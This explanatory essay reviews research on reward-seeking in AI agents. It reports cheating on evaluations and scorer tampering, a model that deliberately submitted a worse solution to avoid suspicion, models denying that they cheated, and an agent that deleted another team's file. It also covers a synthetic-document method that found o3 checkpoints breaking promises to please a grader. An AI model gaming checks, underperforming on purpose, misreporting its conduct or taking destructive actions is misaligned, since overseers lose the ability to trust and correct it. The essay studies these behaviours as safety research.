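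METR's reading fits reward-seeking better than the usual one does, but it leaves other motives open. Students might study a marking scheme to learn what the examiners want, or to get marks they haven't earned. Evaluations don't normally train the system being tested, so there was probably no reward to collect. The agents might have pursued reward because they believed there was some, or they might have been following a habit from training, where learning about the scorer had increased their reward. The incident shows that agents will go to great lengths over a score, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

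Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's account of a version of Claude Mythos that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A system that cared only about the score on that task would have submitted the perfect solution. The model evidently considered that someone might check, but it may have done so to protect the score, to avoid punishment, or because it was imitating how people cheat.

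*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. The denials show that a model's own account of its conduct is a poor guide to its motives, but the motives themselves remain unclear.

A broader comparison followed on 1 December, when the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests. The reward-hacking score in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these results:

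| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test counts several kinds of conduct as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is specification gaming or carelessness, and neither requires an interest in the reward signal. A separate score for tampering would be more informative about Turner's question.

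The large differences between models suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But a low rate of cheating doesn't show that a model isn't pursuing reward. A model that pursues graders' approval won't cheat if it believes its current grader disapproves of cheating.

### A direct test of reward-seeking

Developers can't correct reward-seeking by varying the training situations, the way researchers varied the coin's position in CoinRun, because the policy that correctly predicts the grader gets the highest reward in any situation they add.

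Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a way to test for reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They change what a model believes about its grader and observe whether the model's behaviour changes.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because models recognise the test. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the way the user liked. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that mentioned the preference as a fact. The documents never described how AI models respond to the preference, because a model could then imitate the description.

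Changing beliefs about the grader alone was not enough either. A model that learns that graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law and adopted the style. The final method therefore always sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature f and the users prefer its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of valid answers with the feature, the measure is

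$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users prefer } f)$$

The logit of a share is the logarithm of its odds, so a rise from 98 to 99 per cent increases the logit more than a rise from 50 to 51. A positive result means the model follows the grader.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They then tested checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. These came from a run that used reward to train the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

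In the task with the most striking result, the model promises its supervisor that it will be honest and can then finish the job only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing and the leadership prefers honesty | Broken promises if the preferences are reversed | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

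Before the researchers changed its beliefs, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as in the first condition. It became honest when it learned from documents that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the job finished. Its honesty at that stage of training therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

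A milder version of the test used matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is better. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. There was little change when the documents set users against the leadership, with no grader involved. The method also showed that training gpt-oss-120b to cheat had made it more responsive to graders in general. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the model that had learned to cheat.

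This is the best evidence so far on the dispute, and it counts against the simplest version of Turner's view. If a policy had only acquired habits from past rewards, reading about a grader's preferences should not change which quotation marks it uses. The late checkpoint acted on a belief about what would be rewarded, and this tendency grew during ordinary training by reward.

The result does not meet Turner's conditions. In the promise task, the rewarded choice was often the one that completed the job, and in the style tests both choices completed it. None of the models had to tamper with anything to get a reward from the grader. The closest example to his choice between reward and task is a transcript in which a user asks for an odd number, but the model detects that the grader rewards even numbers and gives an even one. The researchers say they chose such transcripts as illustrations.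 In their tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

The researchers also can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one authority for reasons unrelated to reward. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model more honest, probably because both mentioned honesty so often. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model OpenAI released.

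Evidence from other models suggests that the effect is not limited to o3. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was contributing to that reward. But this would also be true of a model that used the representation only to work out what the task required.

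None of these tests distinguishes a model that values approval as an end from one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as preventing its developers from changing its goals. If nobody will use a grader's scores, the first model should still try to please the grader, but the second has no reason to. Researchers could test for this difference by using invented documents to convince one copy of a model that its grades will affect its training, and another copy that they won't.
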